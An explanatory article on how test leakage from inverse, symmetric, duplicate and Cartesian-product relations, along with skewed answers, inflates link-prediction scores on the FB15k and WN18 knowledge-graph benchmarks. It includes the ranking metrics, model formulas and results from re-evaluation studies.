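# Dataset bias and test leakage in knowledge-graph link-prediction benchmarks (FB15k, WN18 and their successors)

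## How link prediction is tested, and how a test can leak

Link prediction is the task of guessing missing facts in a knowledge graph, a collection of facts stored as links between things. Researchers have published dozens of methods, and for years they compared them mainly on FB15k, a sample of the general-knowledge graph Freebase, and WN18, a sample of the English lexical database WordNet. These comparisons meant much less than they seemed to, because a trivial rule can infer most of the test facts in both datasets from the training facts, and for many other questions a few very common answers are good guesses regardless of the subject. Newer datasets fixed part of the problem but introduced other faults.

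### Knowledge graphs and their gaps

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple (h, r, t) of a head entity h, a relation r and a tail entity t, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Entities can be people, places, films or word meanings, and a relation is the type of link between two of them. An entity's degree is the number of triples it appears in, which may be three for a minor actor and thousands for a large country.

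Even very large knowledge graphs are missing many facts. Freebase held around 1.2 billion triples in 2013, yet Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction*, cite a finding that over 70% of the people in it had no recorded place of birth and over 99% had no recorded ethnicity. Link prediction tries to infer missing facts using only those already in the graph. A query leaves out either the tail, (h, r, ?), as in (Einstein, born in, ?), or the head, (?, r, t), as in (?, works at, Apple).

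### From a large graph to a benchmark

Benchmark builders test link prediction by hiding known facts, because nobody has the right answers for the facts that are really missing from a graph. They take part of a large graph, often the most frequent entities, and split its triples at random into training, validation and test sets. A method learns from the training set. Its developers use the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and they keep the test set for the final measurement. FB15k, for instance, has 483,142 training triples, 50,000 validation triples and 59,071 test triples.

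Building a benchmark from only part of a knowledge graph limits what a score can mean. Li (2026) points out in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that a benchmark covers only the part of a population that its construction keeps. An entity that the builders dropped is never ranked as a possible answer, however plausible it would have been.

The second step introduces chance, since nearly everyone reuses the same single split. Hoyt objects to this in *Current Perspectives on KGEMs in and out of Biomedicine* (2021). Over ten random splits of Hetionet, a biomedical graph, the results of the DistMult model varied so much that it could outperform a rival model, ComplEx, depending on the split.

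### The ranking procedure

A knowledge graph lists true triples and almost never false ones. A triple that is absent may be false, or it may simply be one that nobody has entered. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, give this as the main reason why the field measures ranks and not ordinary accuracy: without known false triples, there is no sound way to count false alarms. The procedure in general use comes from Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2013), in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, who also created FB15k. It runs as follows for a test triple such as (Tim Burton, film, Edward Scissorhands):

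1. Remove the tail, which leaves the query (Tim Burton, film, ?).
2. Put every entity in the dataset into the gap, one after another. Most of the resulting triples are nonsense, such as (Tim Burton, film, Norway).
3. Have the model score each of these triples for plausibility, and sort them from best to worst.
4. Strike out every other candidate that forms a known true triple, whether that triple is in the training, validation or test set.
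5. Record the position of the correct answer in what remains. This is its rank, and 1 is the best possible.
6. Restore the tail, remove the head, and repeat.

Step 4 is filtered ranking, and ranks computed without it are called "raw". *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020) uses the Tim Burton triple to show why the step is needed. If the dataset also contains (Tim Burton, film, Alice in Wonderland), a model that ranks *Alice in Wonderland* first is correct, but raw ranking would still count this as an error. TransE, the model that Bordes and colleagues introduced alongside FB15k, placed the correct answer in the top ten for 34.9% of that dataset's test queries in the raw setting and 47.1% in the filtered one.

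The filter removes only triples that appear in the dataset. Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues (2020) warn in *Bringing Light Into the Dark* that a candidate may be true but missing from the graph, in which case it stays in the list and is treated as false. A model that ranks such a candidate above the test answer then gets a lower score.

How ties are handled also affects the results. The usual formula for the filtered rank is 1 plus the number of remaining candidates that score strictly higher than the correct answer. Taken literally, it gives the correct answer the best place in any tie, so a model that assigns the same score to every entity would get a perfect result. Rossi and colleagues mention this as an extreme case, but something close to it has happened. When Ali and colleagues re-ran a model called SimplE on FB15k and WN18, its results were almost 0% when ties were treated even-handedly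 and much higher when they were broken in the correct answer's favor.

### Three ways to average the ranks

A test yields one rank per query, and two queries per test triple. With n ranks q₁, …, qₙ, the three common summaries are

$$\text{MR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \qquad \text{MRR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{q_i} \qquad \text{Hits@}k=\frac{\text{number of ranks } q_i\le k}{n}$$

MR is the mean rank, and lower is better. MRR is the mean reciprocal rank, and Hits@k is the share of queries with the correct answer in the top k. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose a model answers three queries and ranks the correct answers 1, 2 and 10. The MR is 13/3, and the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3. The table below shows these values and how they change when a single rank changes.

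| Ranks of the correct answers | MR | MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@3 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 10 | 4.33 | 0.533 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 2, 2, 10 | 4.67 | 0.367 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 1,000 | 334.33 | 0.500 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A single very low-ranked answer can make the mean rank much worse, so researchers have largely stopped using it. The same answer barely affects the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is sensitive almost entirely to changes near the top of the list. Slipping from rank i to rank i + 1 lowers a query's reciprocal rank by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for a drop from first to second place. Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026), in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, recommend Hits@k where a user can look over a short list of k answers, and MRR where inspecting each answer takes effort.

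These scores can't be compared directly across datasets, because ranking the right answer near the top is easier when there are fewer candidates. Nations, a small dataset about countries, has 14 entities, so a model that ranks at random gets a Hits@10 of 10/14, or 71%. On WN18RR, a cleaned variant of WN18 with 40,943 entities, the same random model gets about 0.02%. Hoyt and colleagues propose subtracting the score expected by chance and rescaling, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. A model called TuckER scored higher on Nations than on WN18RR before this correction and lower after it.

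The same caution applies when researchers shorten the list of candidate answers to save computing time. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026), for example, reports results from ranking the correct answer against 50 randomly drawn entities. Random scoring would put the correct answer in the top ten about one time in five.

### Two families of model

An embedding model represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and combines a triple's three embeddings into one score. The numbers usually start out random, and training adjusts them so that triples in the training set score higher than corrupted copies whose head or tail has been replaced with a random entity. Entities with similar links tend to end up with similar embeddings, which lets the model give a high score to a triple it wasn't trained on. TransE, DistMult, ComplEx,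 SimplE and TuckER are all embedding models. The individual numbers have no agreed meaning, so it is hard to tell why a trained model ranks one answer above another.

Rule-based models such as AMIE and AnyBURL count explicit if-then patterns in the training triples. Eiter and colleagues give the example that if a person lives in a country where a language is spoken, then the person speaks that language. A rule's confidence is the share of cases matching the if-part for which the graph also contains the then-part. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings in the Biomedical Domain* (2023) describes a rule that AnyBURL learned from drug data, which links a drug's interaction with tachycardia to an interaction with hypotension. The if-part occurred 238 times in training, and the then-part was also present in 150 of those cases, so the rule's confidence is 63%. A candidate answer takes the confidence of the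 best rule that produces it, so anyone can trace a prediction back to its rule.

Absent triples also cause trouble here, because plain confidence counts every one as a counterexample. AMIE counts fewer of them. If the graph lists one house that Alice owns, AMIE treats any other house predicted for Alice as an error. If the graph lists nothing that Bob owns, predictions for Bob do not count against the rule.

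### Leakage

Akrami and colleagues define data leakage as training a model on features that would not be available when someone needs the model for a real prediction. In link prediction, the leaked feature is usually another triple. Suppose the training set contains (Europe, has part, Estonia) and the test set contains (Estonia, part of, Europe). A model can answer the test query (Estonia, part of, ?) without any knowledge of geography if it has learned that "has part" and "part of" are the same relation written in opposite directions. Nobody would need to make this prediction in practice, because anyone who records one triple has also recorded the other.

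If a dataset contains mirror-image triples, a random split will almost certainly put some of them in the test set and their mirror images in training. About 82% of FB15k's triples are in its training set, so if a test triple's mirror image is in the dataset, there is about an 82% chance that it is in training. Hoyt suggests in *Current Perspectives on KGEMs in and out of Biomedicine* that testing on several random splits might have alerted the creators of FB15k and WN18 to the problem, but this seems doubtful because every random split separates the pairs at about the same rate, so the scores would have been inflated on all of them.

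Three relation patterns account for most of the leakage. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, define the first two formally:

- Two relations are reverse relations, also called inverse relations, if (x, r₁, y) implies (y, r₂, x). "Has part" and "part of" are an example.
- A relation is symmetric if (x, r, y) implies (y, r, x). If Ann is married to Bob, Bob is married to Ann. Only one relation is involved, but a graph that stores both directions has two triples, and a random split can send them to different sets.
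- Two relations are duplicates if they link almost the same pairs of entities, as "grandmother of" and "grandma of" would. Akrami and colleagues set the bar for FB15k at 80%: the pairs that the two relations share must make up more than that proportion of each one.

Composition is a different kind of pattern, in which two or more links in a row imply another. If a person's place of birth is Lyon, and Lyon is in France, the person is probably French. An editor could easily enter the birthplace and leave the nationality blank, so a model in real use would have the evidence, and inferring the nationality is the sort of work link prediction is for. Composition is also less reliable than the other patterns, since many people are not citizens of the country where they were born. Embedding models can handle this badly. *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Kim and Kim, 2026)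 shows that several popular models apply a pattern everywhere in the graph once they have fitted a single instance of it.

The boundary is not always this clear. Hoyt's essay describes leakage more loosely, as test triples that anyone could trivially infer from training triples, so an easy composition would count as a leak. The definition from Akrami and colleagues depends on whether the evidence would have been available, and therefore on how the graph was built. They accept that some reverse triples are worth predicting, for instance when two relations merely correlate or when data collection does not supply both directions together.

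### Skew

Even without leakage, some test queries are easy because one answer is very common. If most of the people in a dataset are American, "United States" is a good answer to any query about nationality, including when the model has no other information about the person. A popularity baseline ranks answers only by how often they occur with the relation in training and ignores the entity in the query. AnyBURL can learn the same pattern as rules with an empty if-part, each of which proposes one fixed answer.

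This is skew. Unlike a leaked triple, it is legitimate evidence, since a person filling gaps in a real graph would also know that most of its people are American. But it distorts the average score, because the metrics weight every test triple equally and an entity of degree 5,000 affects far more queries than an entity of degree two. Rossi and colleagues observe that a method can therefore do well by attending to a few over-represented entities and neglecting the rest of the graph. Deleting leaked triples does not correct this, and a dataset can easily have one fault without the other.

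### What the filter does not filter

Filtered ranking deletes competitors from the list of candidate answers but leaves every training triple in place, so it does not remove leakage. Cleaning is a separate operation that deletes triples or whole relations from a dataset. The two are easy to confuse because papers also use "filtered" for cleaned datasets. For example, *KG20C & KG20C-QA* (2025) describes WN18RR and FB15k-237, the cleaned variants of WN18 and FB15k, as having "filtered splits to remove leakage".

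In the Estonia example, the filter would remove every other entity that the dataset records Estonia as part of. Europe stays in the list because it is the answer under test, and (Europe, has part, Estonia) stays in the training set. The filter even helps a method that exploits the leak. If the reverse rule also gives the Baltic states as an answer, and the dataset records Estonia as part of them, the filter removes the only candidate that could have ranked above Europe. Akrami and colleagues built a model that only looks for pairs of relations with more than 80% overlap and copies answers from one to the other. Under filtered ranking, it put the correct entity first for 96.4% of the WN18 test queries.

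## WN18: a dataset that one rule nearly solves

WN18 is the clearest case of leakage among the link-prediction benchmarks because nearly every triple has a counterpart that links the same two entities in the opposite direction. Bordes and colleagues released it in 2013 together with FB15k. They built it from WordNet, which groups English words into sets of synonyms and records relations between the sets. Each set represents one word sense, so "bank" the institution and "bank" the side of a river are separate entities. According to *Graph Collaborative Attention Network for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2025), the creators repeatedly filtered out rare entities and relations. This left 40,943 word senses, the 18 relations that give the dataset its name, and 151,442 triples. The average sense appears in only about seven triples.

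### Seven pairs and a few symmetric relations

WordNet records most links from both ends. A reader who looks up "cat" can move up to the more general "feline", and a reader who looks up "feline" can move down to "cat". In WN18 these are two triples, (cat, hypernym, feline) and (feline, hyponym, cat), with two different relations. Fourteen of the 18 relations form pairs of this kind:

| Relation | Its reverse | What the pair links |
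|---|---|---|
| hypernym | hyponym | a sense and a more general one |
| instance hypernym | instance hyponym | an individual and the kind of thing it is |
| member meronym | member holonym | a group and its members |
| has part | part of | a whole and its parts |
| synset domain topic of | member of domain topic | a sense and its subject field |
| synset domain usage of | member of domain usage | a sense and a type of usage, such as slang |
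| synset domain region of | member of domain region | a sense and the region where people use it |

Akrami and colleagues count three more relations as symmetric: "verb group", "similar to" and "derivationally related form". For example, WN18 contains both (begin, verb group, start) and (start, verb group, begin). *Predicting Semantic Relations using Global Graph Properties* (2018) counts the only remaining relation, "also see", as a fourth symmetric one.

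### Why a random split had to leak

WN18 has 141,442 triples in its training set and 5,000 each in its validation and test sets. As on FB15k, the chance that a test triple's mirror image is in training depends on the training set's share of the data. Here the training set holds 93.4% of the 151,441 triples other than the test triple itself, so if every test triple had a mirror image somewhere in the dataset, about 4,670 of the 5,000 would have it in training. Akrami and colleagues counted 4,658.

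*LineaRE* (2020) reports that for 72.22% of the test triples, the training set contains the same two entities in reverse order under a different relation, as with hypernym and hyponym. For another 21.74%, it contains them in reverse order under the same relation. Together these are 93.96% of the test set, or 4,698 triples, 40 more than Akrami and colleagues found. The difference may come from "also see", which they did not count as symmetric. About half of the remaining test triples follow from a path of two or three training triples. The other half, 3% of the test set, follow from neither a reversed triple nor such a path.

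The training set also contains about 65,000 examples of the rule that solves the test. Akrami and colleagues found that 130,791 of its triples, or 92.5%, belong to pairs with both halves in the training set. The dataset's creators could have avoided the problem by always putting both halves of a pair in the same set.

### The inverse model

*Predicting Semantic Relations using Global Graph Properties* traces the discovery of the leak to a paper from 2013, the year WN18 came out. In 2015, Toutanova and Chen showed in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* that a simple model built on directly observable graph features did surprisingly well on WN18 and FB15k compared with embedding models. Even so, researchers kept proposing new methods with WN18 scores as their main evidence.

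Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, suggest that this happened because nobody had measured how bad the leak was. To measure it, they built a program that can do nothing except exploit mirror images. They call it the inverse model, and it works as follows:

1. Take every pair of relations r₁ and r₂. Count how often a training triple (s, r₁, o) comes with a training triple (o, r₂, s).
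2. Set a threshold of 0.99 − (f_v + f_t), where f_v and f_t are the shares of the whole dataset that the validation and test sets take up.
3. If the two relations occur together at least that often, treat them as reverses of each other.
4. For each test triple, look for mirror images outside the test set, using the relations matched in step 3.
5. If there are k matches, share out the top k ranks among them at random. If there are none, give the correct answer a random rank.

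The threshold accounts for the triples that the split removes from training. For WN18, f_v and f_t are both 5,000/151,442, or 0.033, so about 6.6% of the triples go to validation and test. Even if two relations are perfect reverses in the full dataset, only about 93.4% of their training triples will still have their partners in training. A fixed threshold of 0.99 would therefore reject hypernym and hyponym. The adjusted threshold is 0.99 − 0.066 = 0.924, one percentage point below the rate that perfect reverses should reach. The method also finds symmetric relations, since a symmetric relation is its own reverse.

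Dettmers and colleagues compared the inverse model with the embedding models of the time. Their own model, ConvE, processes the embeddings with the kind of neural-network layer used in image recognition.

| Model | MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-GCN | .814 | .697 | .964 |
| DistMult | .822 | .728 | .936 |
| ComplEx | .941 | .936 | .947 |
| ANALOGY | .942 | .939 | .947 |
| ConvE | .943 | .935 | .956 |
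| Inverse model | .963 | .953 | .964 |

The inverse model has the best MRR and Hits@1, and it ties for the best Hits@10. One of its scores must be slightly off, because with a Hits@1 of .953 and a Hits@3 of .964, the MRR can't be higher than about .962. Its mean rank on WN18 is 740, worse than ConvE's 374, because of the random guesses in step 5. About 3.6% of the queries get a random rank among 40,943 candidates, which adds about 737 to the average. The model also reached state-of-the-art scores on FB15k by several measures.

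The rule's lead over the embedding models means less than the fact that it matches them, because step 4 searches both the training and validation triples, while the embedding models learn only from the training triples. The validation set should contain the reverses of about 165 more test triples (3.3% of the total). That would raise the share of queries with a match from about 93.4% to 96.7%, close to the model's Hits@10 of 96.4%. The overlap rule that Akrami and colleagues built probably uses validation triples too, since its Hits@1 of 96.4% exceeds the share of test triples with a reverse in training.

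A fairer comparison uses rules learned from the training set alone. Akrami and colleagues ran the rule miner AMIE this way and got a Hits@1 of 93.9%, almost exactly the share of test triples that have a mirror image in training (93.96%). The embedding models they ran did only about as well as these simple rules, with a Hits@1 of 93.7% for ComplEx, 93.9% for ConvE, 94.4% for RotatE and 94.6% for TuckER.

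### How embedding models learn the same shortcut

Embedding models contain no explicit rules, but their scoring formulas make the same shortcut easy to learn. Differences between the formulas explain most of the differences between the models' WN18 scores.

**TransE** treats a relation as a step from one point to another. It gives each entity and relation a vector and scores a triple by how close the head plus the relation comes to the tail:

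$$f(h,r,t) = -\lVert \mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{t}\rVert$$

Training on (cat, hypernym, feline) pushes **cat** + **hypernym** towards **feline**, and training on (feline, hyponym, cat) pushes **feline** + **hyponym** towards **cat**. Both can hold exactly if **hyponym** = −**hypernym**. A triple and its inverse then get identical scores, because ‖**t** − **r** − **h**‖ = ‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖, so a model that has fitted one in training will score the other highly in the test.

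Symmetric relations do not fit this scheme. If **begin** + **r** ≈ **start** and **start** + **r** ≈ **begin**, adding the two gives 2**r** ≈ 0, so the relation vector must be close to zero. Sun and colleagues point out that this pushes entities linked by a symmetric relation towards each other. It also affects the ranking. With **r** = 0, the entity closest to **begin** + **r** is "begin" itself, and filtered ranking leaves it in the list because (begin, verb group, begin) is not a known triple. The correct answer can therefore rank second at best unless the two embeddings coincide.

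**DistMult** multiplies the three vectors number by number and adds up the products:

$$f(h,r,t) = \sum_k h_k\, r_k\, t_k$$

DistMult always gives (h, r, t) and (t, r, h) the same score because the order of multiplication makes no difference. This suits symmetric relations. The model can also handle a reverse pair by giving both relations similar vectors, but then its scores don't distinguish the two directions. For the query (cat, hypernym, ?), it gives high scores both to "feline" and to narrower kinds of cat, and the filter leaves the narrower kinds in the ranking because they are wrong answers. The correct answer usually stays near the top but often isn't first, which fits DistMult's Hits@10 of .936 and Hits@1 of .728.

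**ComplEx** solves this with complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The conjugate of a + bi is a − bi, written with a bar. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, use the conjugate of the tail and keep only the real part of the sum:

$$f(h,r,t) = \mathrm{Re}\Big(\sum_k h_k\, r_k\, \bar{t}_k\Big)$$

Swapping head and tail now changes the score, so the model can represent direction. Since taking the conjugate of a number doesn't change its real part, the formula also satisfies

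$$f(t,\bar{r},h) = f(h,r,t)$$

In ComplEx, if the vector for hyponym is the complex conjugate of the vector for hypernym, the triple (x, hypernym, y) always gets the same score as (y, hyponym, x). If all the numbers in a relation's vector are real, the vector is its own conjugate and the relation is symmetric. ComplEx can therefore represent both the inverse and the symmetric relations that cause leakage in WN18, while still scoring the two directions of an asymmetric relation differently.

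Trouillon and colleagues published an MRR for each of the 18 relations, and the results mostly follow these formulas:

| Relation | ComplEx | DistMult | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypernym | .953 | .791 | .446 |
| hyponym | .946 | .710 | .361 |
| instance hypernym | .965 | .943 | .961 |
| derivationally related form | .946 | .940 | .384 |
| verb group | .936 | .897 | .323 |
| similar to | 1.000 | 1.000 | .244 |
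| also see | .603 | .607 | .279 |

TransE does badly on every symmetric relation. DistMult falls behind ComplEx mainly on the hierarchical relations, but hardly at all on "instance hypernym", probably because an individual, such as a particular person, has no instances of its own, so there are no wrong answers from the opposite direction. ComplEx drops only on "also see", to .603, which would make sense if fewer of those links run both ways. TransE also scores poorly on hypernym and hyponym, partly because one sense can have many hyponyms and TransE pulls them all towards the single point **h** + **r**.

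Trouillon and colleagues took these results to confirm their model's advantage on relations that run in one direction. They were right, but on WN18 that advantage mostly consists of copying a training triple with its head and tail in the correct order.

Sun and colleagues checked whether a trained model stores the shortcut in its vectors. Their model, RotatE, represents a relation as a set of rotations, one angle for each number in the embedding, so two relations are reverses if their angles cancel out. After training it on WN18, they added the angles for hypernym to those for hyponym, and every sum was 0 or a full turn. The angles for "similar to" were all either 0 or half a turn, the only rotations that return an entity to its starting point when applied twice.

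By then researchers were designing models around these patterns. Xu and Li (2019), in *Relation Embedding with Dihedral Group in Knowledge Graph*, list symmetry and inversion among the properties they want a model to have. Their model, DihEdral, represents each relation as a matrix and the reverse relation as the inverse matrix. *LineaRE* describes modeling inversion and symmetry as the key to link prediction on WN18. Both patterns occur in real knowledge graphs, so it is reasonable to want a model to handle them. But WN18 tests for little else, and a model can get about 94% of the answers right without learning anything about which senses are similar.

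### What remains without the mirrored queries

To see how much of the models' success comes from the leak, Akrami and colleagues compared five newer models with TransE and examined the test triples on which each newer model did better. For Hits@1, between 98.4% and 99.1% of these triples had a reverse or duplicate triple in training. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because about 93% of all WN18 test triples have a reverse in training, so even a random selection would show a high figure. With MRR, the figure for RotatE is 94.0%, barely above that background rate.

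Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo (2021), in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings or Bias Graph Embeddings?*, ran a more direct test. They took models already trained on WN18, left the training set alone, and recomputed the scores after dropping the test queries that an inverse relation, a symmetric relation, or either one affects. These are the MRRs for five of their nine models:

| Model | All queries | Without inverse | Without symmetric | Without either |
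|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | .951 | .827 | .937 | .295 |
| TuckER | .951 | .826 | .938 | .290 |
| CrossE | .834 | .797 | .793 | .208 |
| TransE | .646 | .334 | .713 | .135 |
| AnyBURL (rules) | .953 | .833 | .940 | .318 |

Removing only the inverse queries or only the symmetric ones has a modest effect on most models, because the other kind still makes up most of what is left. Going by the shares in *LineaRE*, about 78% of the queries left after removing the inverse ones are symmetric. When both kinds are removed, ComplEx falls from .951 to .295, and it ranks the correct answer first for 21.5% of queries, down from 94.4%. The rule-based AnyBURL loses about as much, so the drop isn't limited to embedding models.

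TransE does poorly on symmetric relations. Removing the inverse queries lowers its Hits@1 from .406 to .009, as the zero-vector argument predicts for a test made up mostly of symmetric relations. Removing the symmetric queries instead raises it to .514. TransE's MRR on WN18 also depends heavily on training. Trouillon and colleagues reported .454, compared with .646 here. Sun and colleagues raised the MRR from .433 to .736 just by giving more weight to the false triples that the model currently scores as most plausible.

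The low scores in the last column come from a small sample, only about 300 of the 5,000 test triples if the study dropped the same ones that *LineaRE* counts. These triples should still be fairly typical of WN18, since most of them escaped the leak only because their mirror images happened to land in validation or test. The more important limitation is that the models trained on data full of mirrored pairs, so these scores don't show how well the models would do after training on a graph without such pairs.

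Rossi and colleagues also doubt that a perfect model could do much better on the remaining facts. They suggest that many may be impossible to infer from the training triples, even for a person, and propose asking human workers to try. If they are right, an MRR of around .3 reflects the difficulty of the questions as much as the weakness of the models. Skewed answers are not part of the explanation on WN18, since none of its 10,000 test queries met this study's three definitions of bias.

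Dettmers and colleagues recommended that researchers stop using WN18 and created a replacement, WN18RR, which keeps one relation from each reverse pair. In 2020, Akrami and colleagues went further and objected to reporting WN18 results even alongside WN18RR results, as though WN18 were merely an easier version of the same test. *Graph Collaborative Attention Network for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* still lists WN18 among its datasets in 2025.

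## FB15k: redundant relations inherited from Freebase

FB15k has 1,345 relations, so no single pattern covers it as fully as reverse relations cover WN18. It still leaks for a similar reason, because Freebase recorded many facts several times under different relation names and FB15k inherited the repetitions. Akrami and colleagues classified the 1,100 relations in its test set and found only 106 free of the three problems they looked for: reverse relations, duplicate relations, and relations that link every entity in one set to every entity in another.

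### How the dataset came out of Freebase

Freebase had more than 80 million entities in 2013, and Bordes and colleagues wanted a sample small enough to experiment on. They kept only entities that also appeared in Wikipedia, according to the Wikilinks database, and required at least 100 mentions in Freebase for each entity and relation. This left 14,951 entities, 1,345 relations and 592,213 triples, and they split the triples at random.

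These thresholds favor well-documented entities, so FB15k is much denser than WN18. The average FB15k entity appears in about 79 triples, compared with about seven for the average WN18 word sense. According to Dettmers and colleagues, much of FB15k's content concerns films, actors, awards, sports and sports teams.

Bordes and colleagues removed the relations in their copy of Freebase that had names beginning with an exclamation mark, such as "!/people/person/nationality". These only swapped the head and tail of the relation without the mark. But Freebase also had reverse relations with ordinary names, and they kept those.

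Several years later, Akrami and colleagues needed the version of Freebase that FB15k came from to find out which relations Freebase recorded as inverses of each other. FB15k's creators could not remember the version's date, so Akrami and colleagues compared FB15k with the public snapshots from the months before its publication. The best match was the May 5, 2013 snapshot, which contains 99.54% of FB15k's triples.

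### Two directions for each fact

Freebase stored each new fact as a pair of triples, one in each direction. Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and colleagues (2023) explain in *Comprehensive Analysis of Freebase and Dataset Creation for Robust Evaluation* that this made the graph easier to search, because a query could start from either end. For example, the triple (A Room with a View, film/directed_by, James Ivory) has a partner that runs from the director to the film under the relation "director/film". Another relation, "reverse_property", marks these two relations as reverses of each other.

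Using this official list, Akrami and colleagues found that 338,340 of FB15k's 483,142 training triples, or 70.0%, belong to reverse pairs with both triples in the training set. Of the 59,071 test triples, 41,529, or 70.3%, have their reverse in the training set.

FB15k's test figure of 70.3% is lower than WN18's 93%, partly because FB15k's training set holds a smaller share of the triples, 81.6%. An estimated 86% of FB15k's triples have a reverse somewhere in the dataset (70.3% divided by 81.6%). If Bordes and colleagues had put as large a share of the triples into training as they did for WN18, about 80% of the test triples would have had a reverse in training.

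### Facts with more than two participants

A triple has room for only two entities, but many facts involve more. A film-award nomination connects an award, a film and one or more nominees. Freebase represented such a fact with an extra node, called a mediator node, and linked each participant to it. Take the nomination of *A Room with a View* for the BAFTA Award for Best Film, with its director, James Ivory, as a nominee. If N is the mediator node for this one nomination, the links include:

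1. (BAFTA Award for Best Film, award_category/nominees, N)
2. (N, award_nomination/nominated_for, A Room with a View)
3. (N, award_nomination/award_nominee, James Ivory)

For many mediator nodes, Freebase also had joined edges that skip the node and link one participant directly to another. Joining links 1 and 2 gives a triple from the award to the film, and its relation name combines the two original names into "award_category/nominees . award_nomination/nominated_for". FB15k has the joined edges but no mediator nodes. Akrami and colleagues count 396,148 joined triples in it, 67% of the dataset, and 707 joined relations out of 1,345.

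Joining multiplies the number of triples. A fact with n participants contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair can have an edge in both directions, so one fact can turn into n(n − 1) triples. With three participants, the nomination yields up to six:

| Head | Joined relation, in plain words | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| BAFTA Award for Best Film | has nominated film | A Room with a View |
| A Room with a View | has nomination for award | BAFTA Award for Best Film |
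| BAFTA Award for Best Film | has nominee | James Ivory |
| James Ivory | has nomination for award | BAFTA Award for Best Film |
| A Room with a View | has nominee | James Ivory |
| James Ivory | has nomination for film | A Room with a View |

Suppose all six triples are in the dataset and a random split puts the fourth, from Ivory to the award, in the test set. Its reverse, the third triple, has an 82% chance of being in training. A second route to the answer goes from Ivory to the film and from the film to the award. Each of these two links exists in both directions, so at least one direction is in training about 97% of the time, and the whole route is available about 93% of the time. This route is less reliable than a reverse triple, since the film may have nominations for awards that do not involve Ivory. But it does not depend on reverse triples, and would still be available about two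 thirds of the time if someone removed one direction of every pair.

Joined edges also lose information. A director's nomination for a film, the film's nomination for an award and the director's nomination for that award produce the same triples whether they come from one event or three. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues point out that the pairs are not enough to reconstruct the original fact.

Experiments by Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that joined relations are unusually easy to predict. One of their versions of the full Freebase replaces mediator nodes with joined edges and leaves out reverse triples. On that version, TransE's MRR was .90 on the joined relations and .60 on the ordinary ones. ComplEx scored .90 and .66, and RotatE .92 and .76. They leave the cause open, but routes through a third participant may be part of it. TransE's overall MRR of .67 implies that only about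 a quarter of the test triples in that version were joined, compared with two thirds of all triples in FB15k.

### Duplicate relations

Joined edges also create pairs of relations that have different names but link nearly the same entities. To find them automatically, Akrami and colleagues collected the head–tail pairs of each relation r into a set,

$$T_r=\{(h,t) : (h,r,t)\ \text{is in the graph}\}$$

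and called two relations duplicates if

$$\frac{|T_{r_1}\cap T_{r_2}|}{|T_{r_1}|}>0.8 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|T_{r_1}\cap T_{r_2}|}{|T_{r_2}|}>0.8$$

Here |T| is the number of pairs in a set, and ∩ gives the pairs two sets share. Both conditions are needed. Every pair in "capital of" is also in "located in", so the first ratio is 100%, but few pairs in "located in" are also in "capital of", so the second ratio is low and the two relations are not duplicates.

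Reverse duplicates are relations that link nearly the same pairs in opposite directions. The test is the same, except that each pair in the second set is turned around before the comparison:

$$\frac{|T_{r_1}\cap T_{r_2}^{-1}|}{|T_{r_1}|}>0.8 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|T_{r_1}\cap T_{r_2}^{-1}|}{|T_{r_2}|}>0.8, \qquad T_r^{-1}=\{(t,h) : (h,t)\in T_r\}$$

Football positions show how duplicates arise. The relation "football_position/players" links a position, such as quarterback, to everyone who plays it over their career. A joined relation, "sports_position/players . football_roster_position/player", links the position to everyone who fills it on some team's roster. Most players keep one position throughout their careers, so the pairs the two relations share make up 87% of the first and 97% of the second. A third relation links a player to their position on their current team's roster, which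 makes it a reverse duplicate of the first, with overlaps of 88% and 97%.

FB15k has 84 pairs of duplicate relations and 67 pairs of reverse duplicates. At least one relation is joined in 80 of the duplicate pairs and 63 of the reverse-duplicate pairs, so nearly all of this redundancy comes from the way Freebase handled mediator nodes. These duplicates affect far fewer triples than the reverse relations do. In the test set, 2,701 triples have a duplicate in training and 1,847 have a reverse duplicate, while 41,529 have an official reverse.

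The formulas measure overlap rather than meaning, and Akrami and colleagues say checking each pair by hand was not feasible. The leftover pairs can carry real information. In the football example, they may include players who changed position, and a model that copies one relation into the other would get those players wrong.

### Cartesian product relations

Cartesian product relations are also easy to predict, because they link every head in one set to every tail in another. In FB15k, for example, the relation "travel_destination/climate . travel_destination_monthly_climate/month" links cities to months. Every city has a climate in every month, so every combination is true.

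In Freebase, this relation had a purpose because a mediator node connected Tokyo and January to an average low temperature of 34 degrees Fahrenheit, the high temperature and the rainfall. Predicting the temperature would be useful, but joining the edges removed the numbers and left only the fact that Tokyo has a climate in January. Similarly, FB15k links teams to playing positions, so a model gets credit for predicting that a professional American football team has a quarterback.

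To detect these relations, Akrami and colleagues compared the number of triples with the number of possible combinations. If S_r is the set of heads that occur with relation r and O_r the set of tails, they classed r as a Cartesian product relation when

$$\frac{|T_r|}{|S_r|\times|O_r|}>0.8$$

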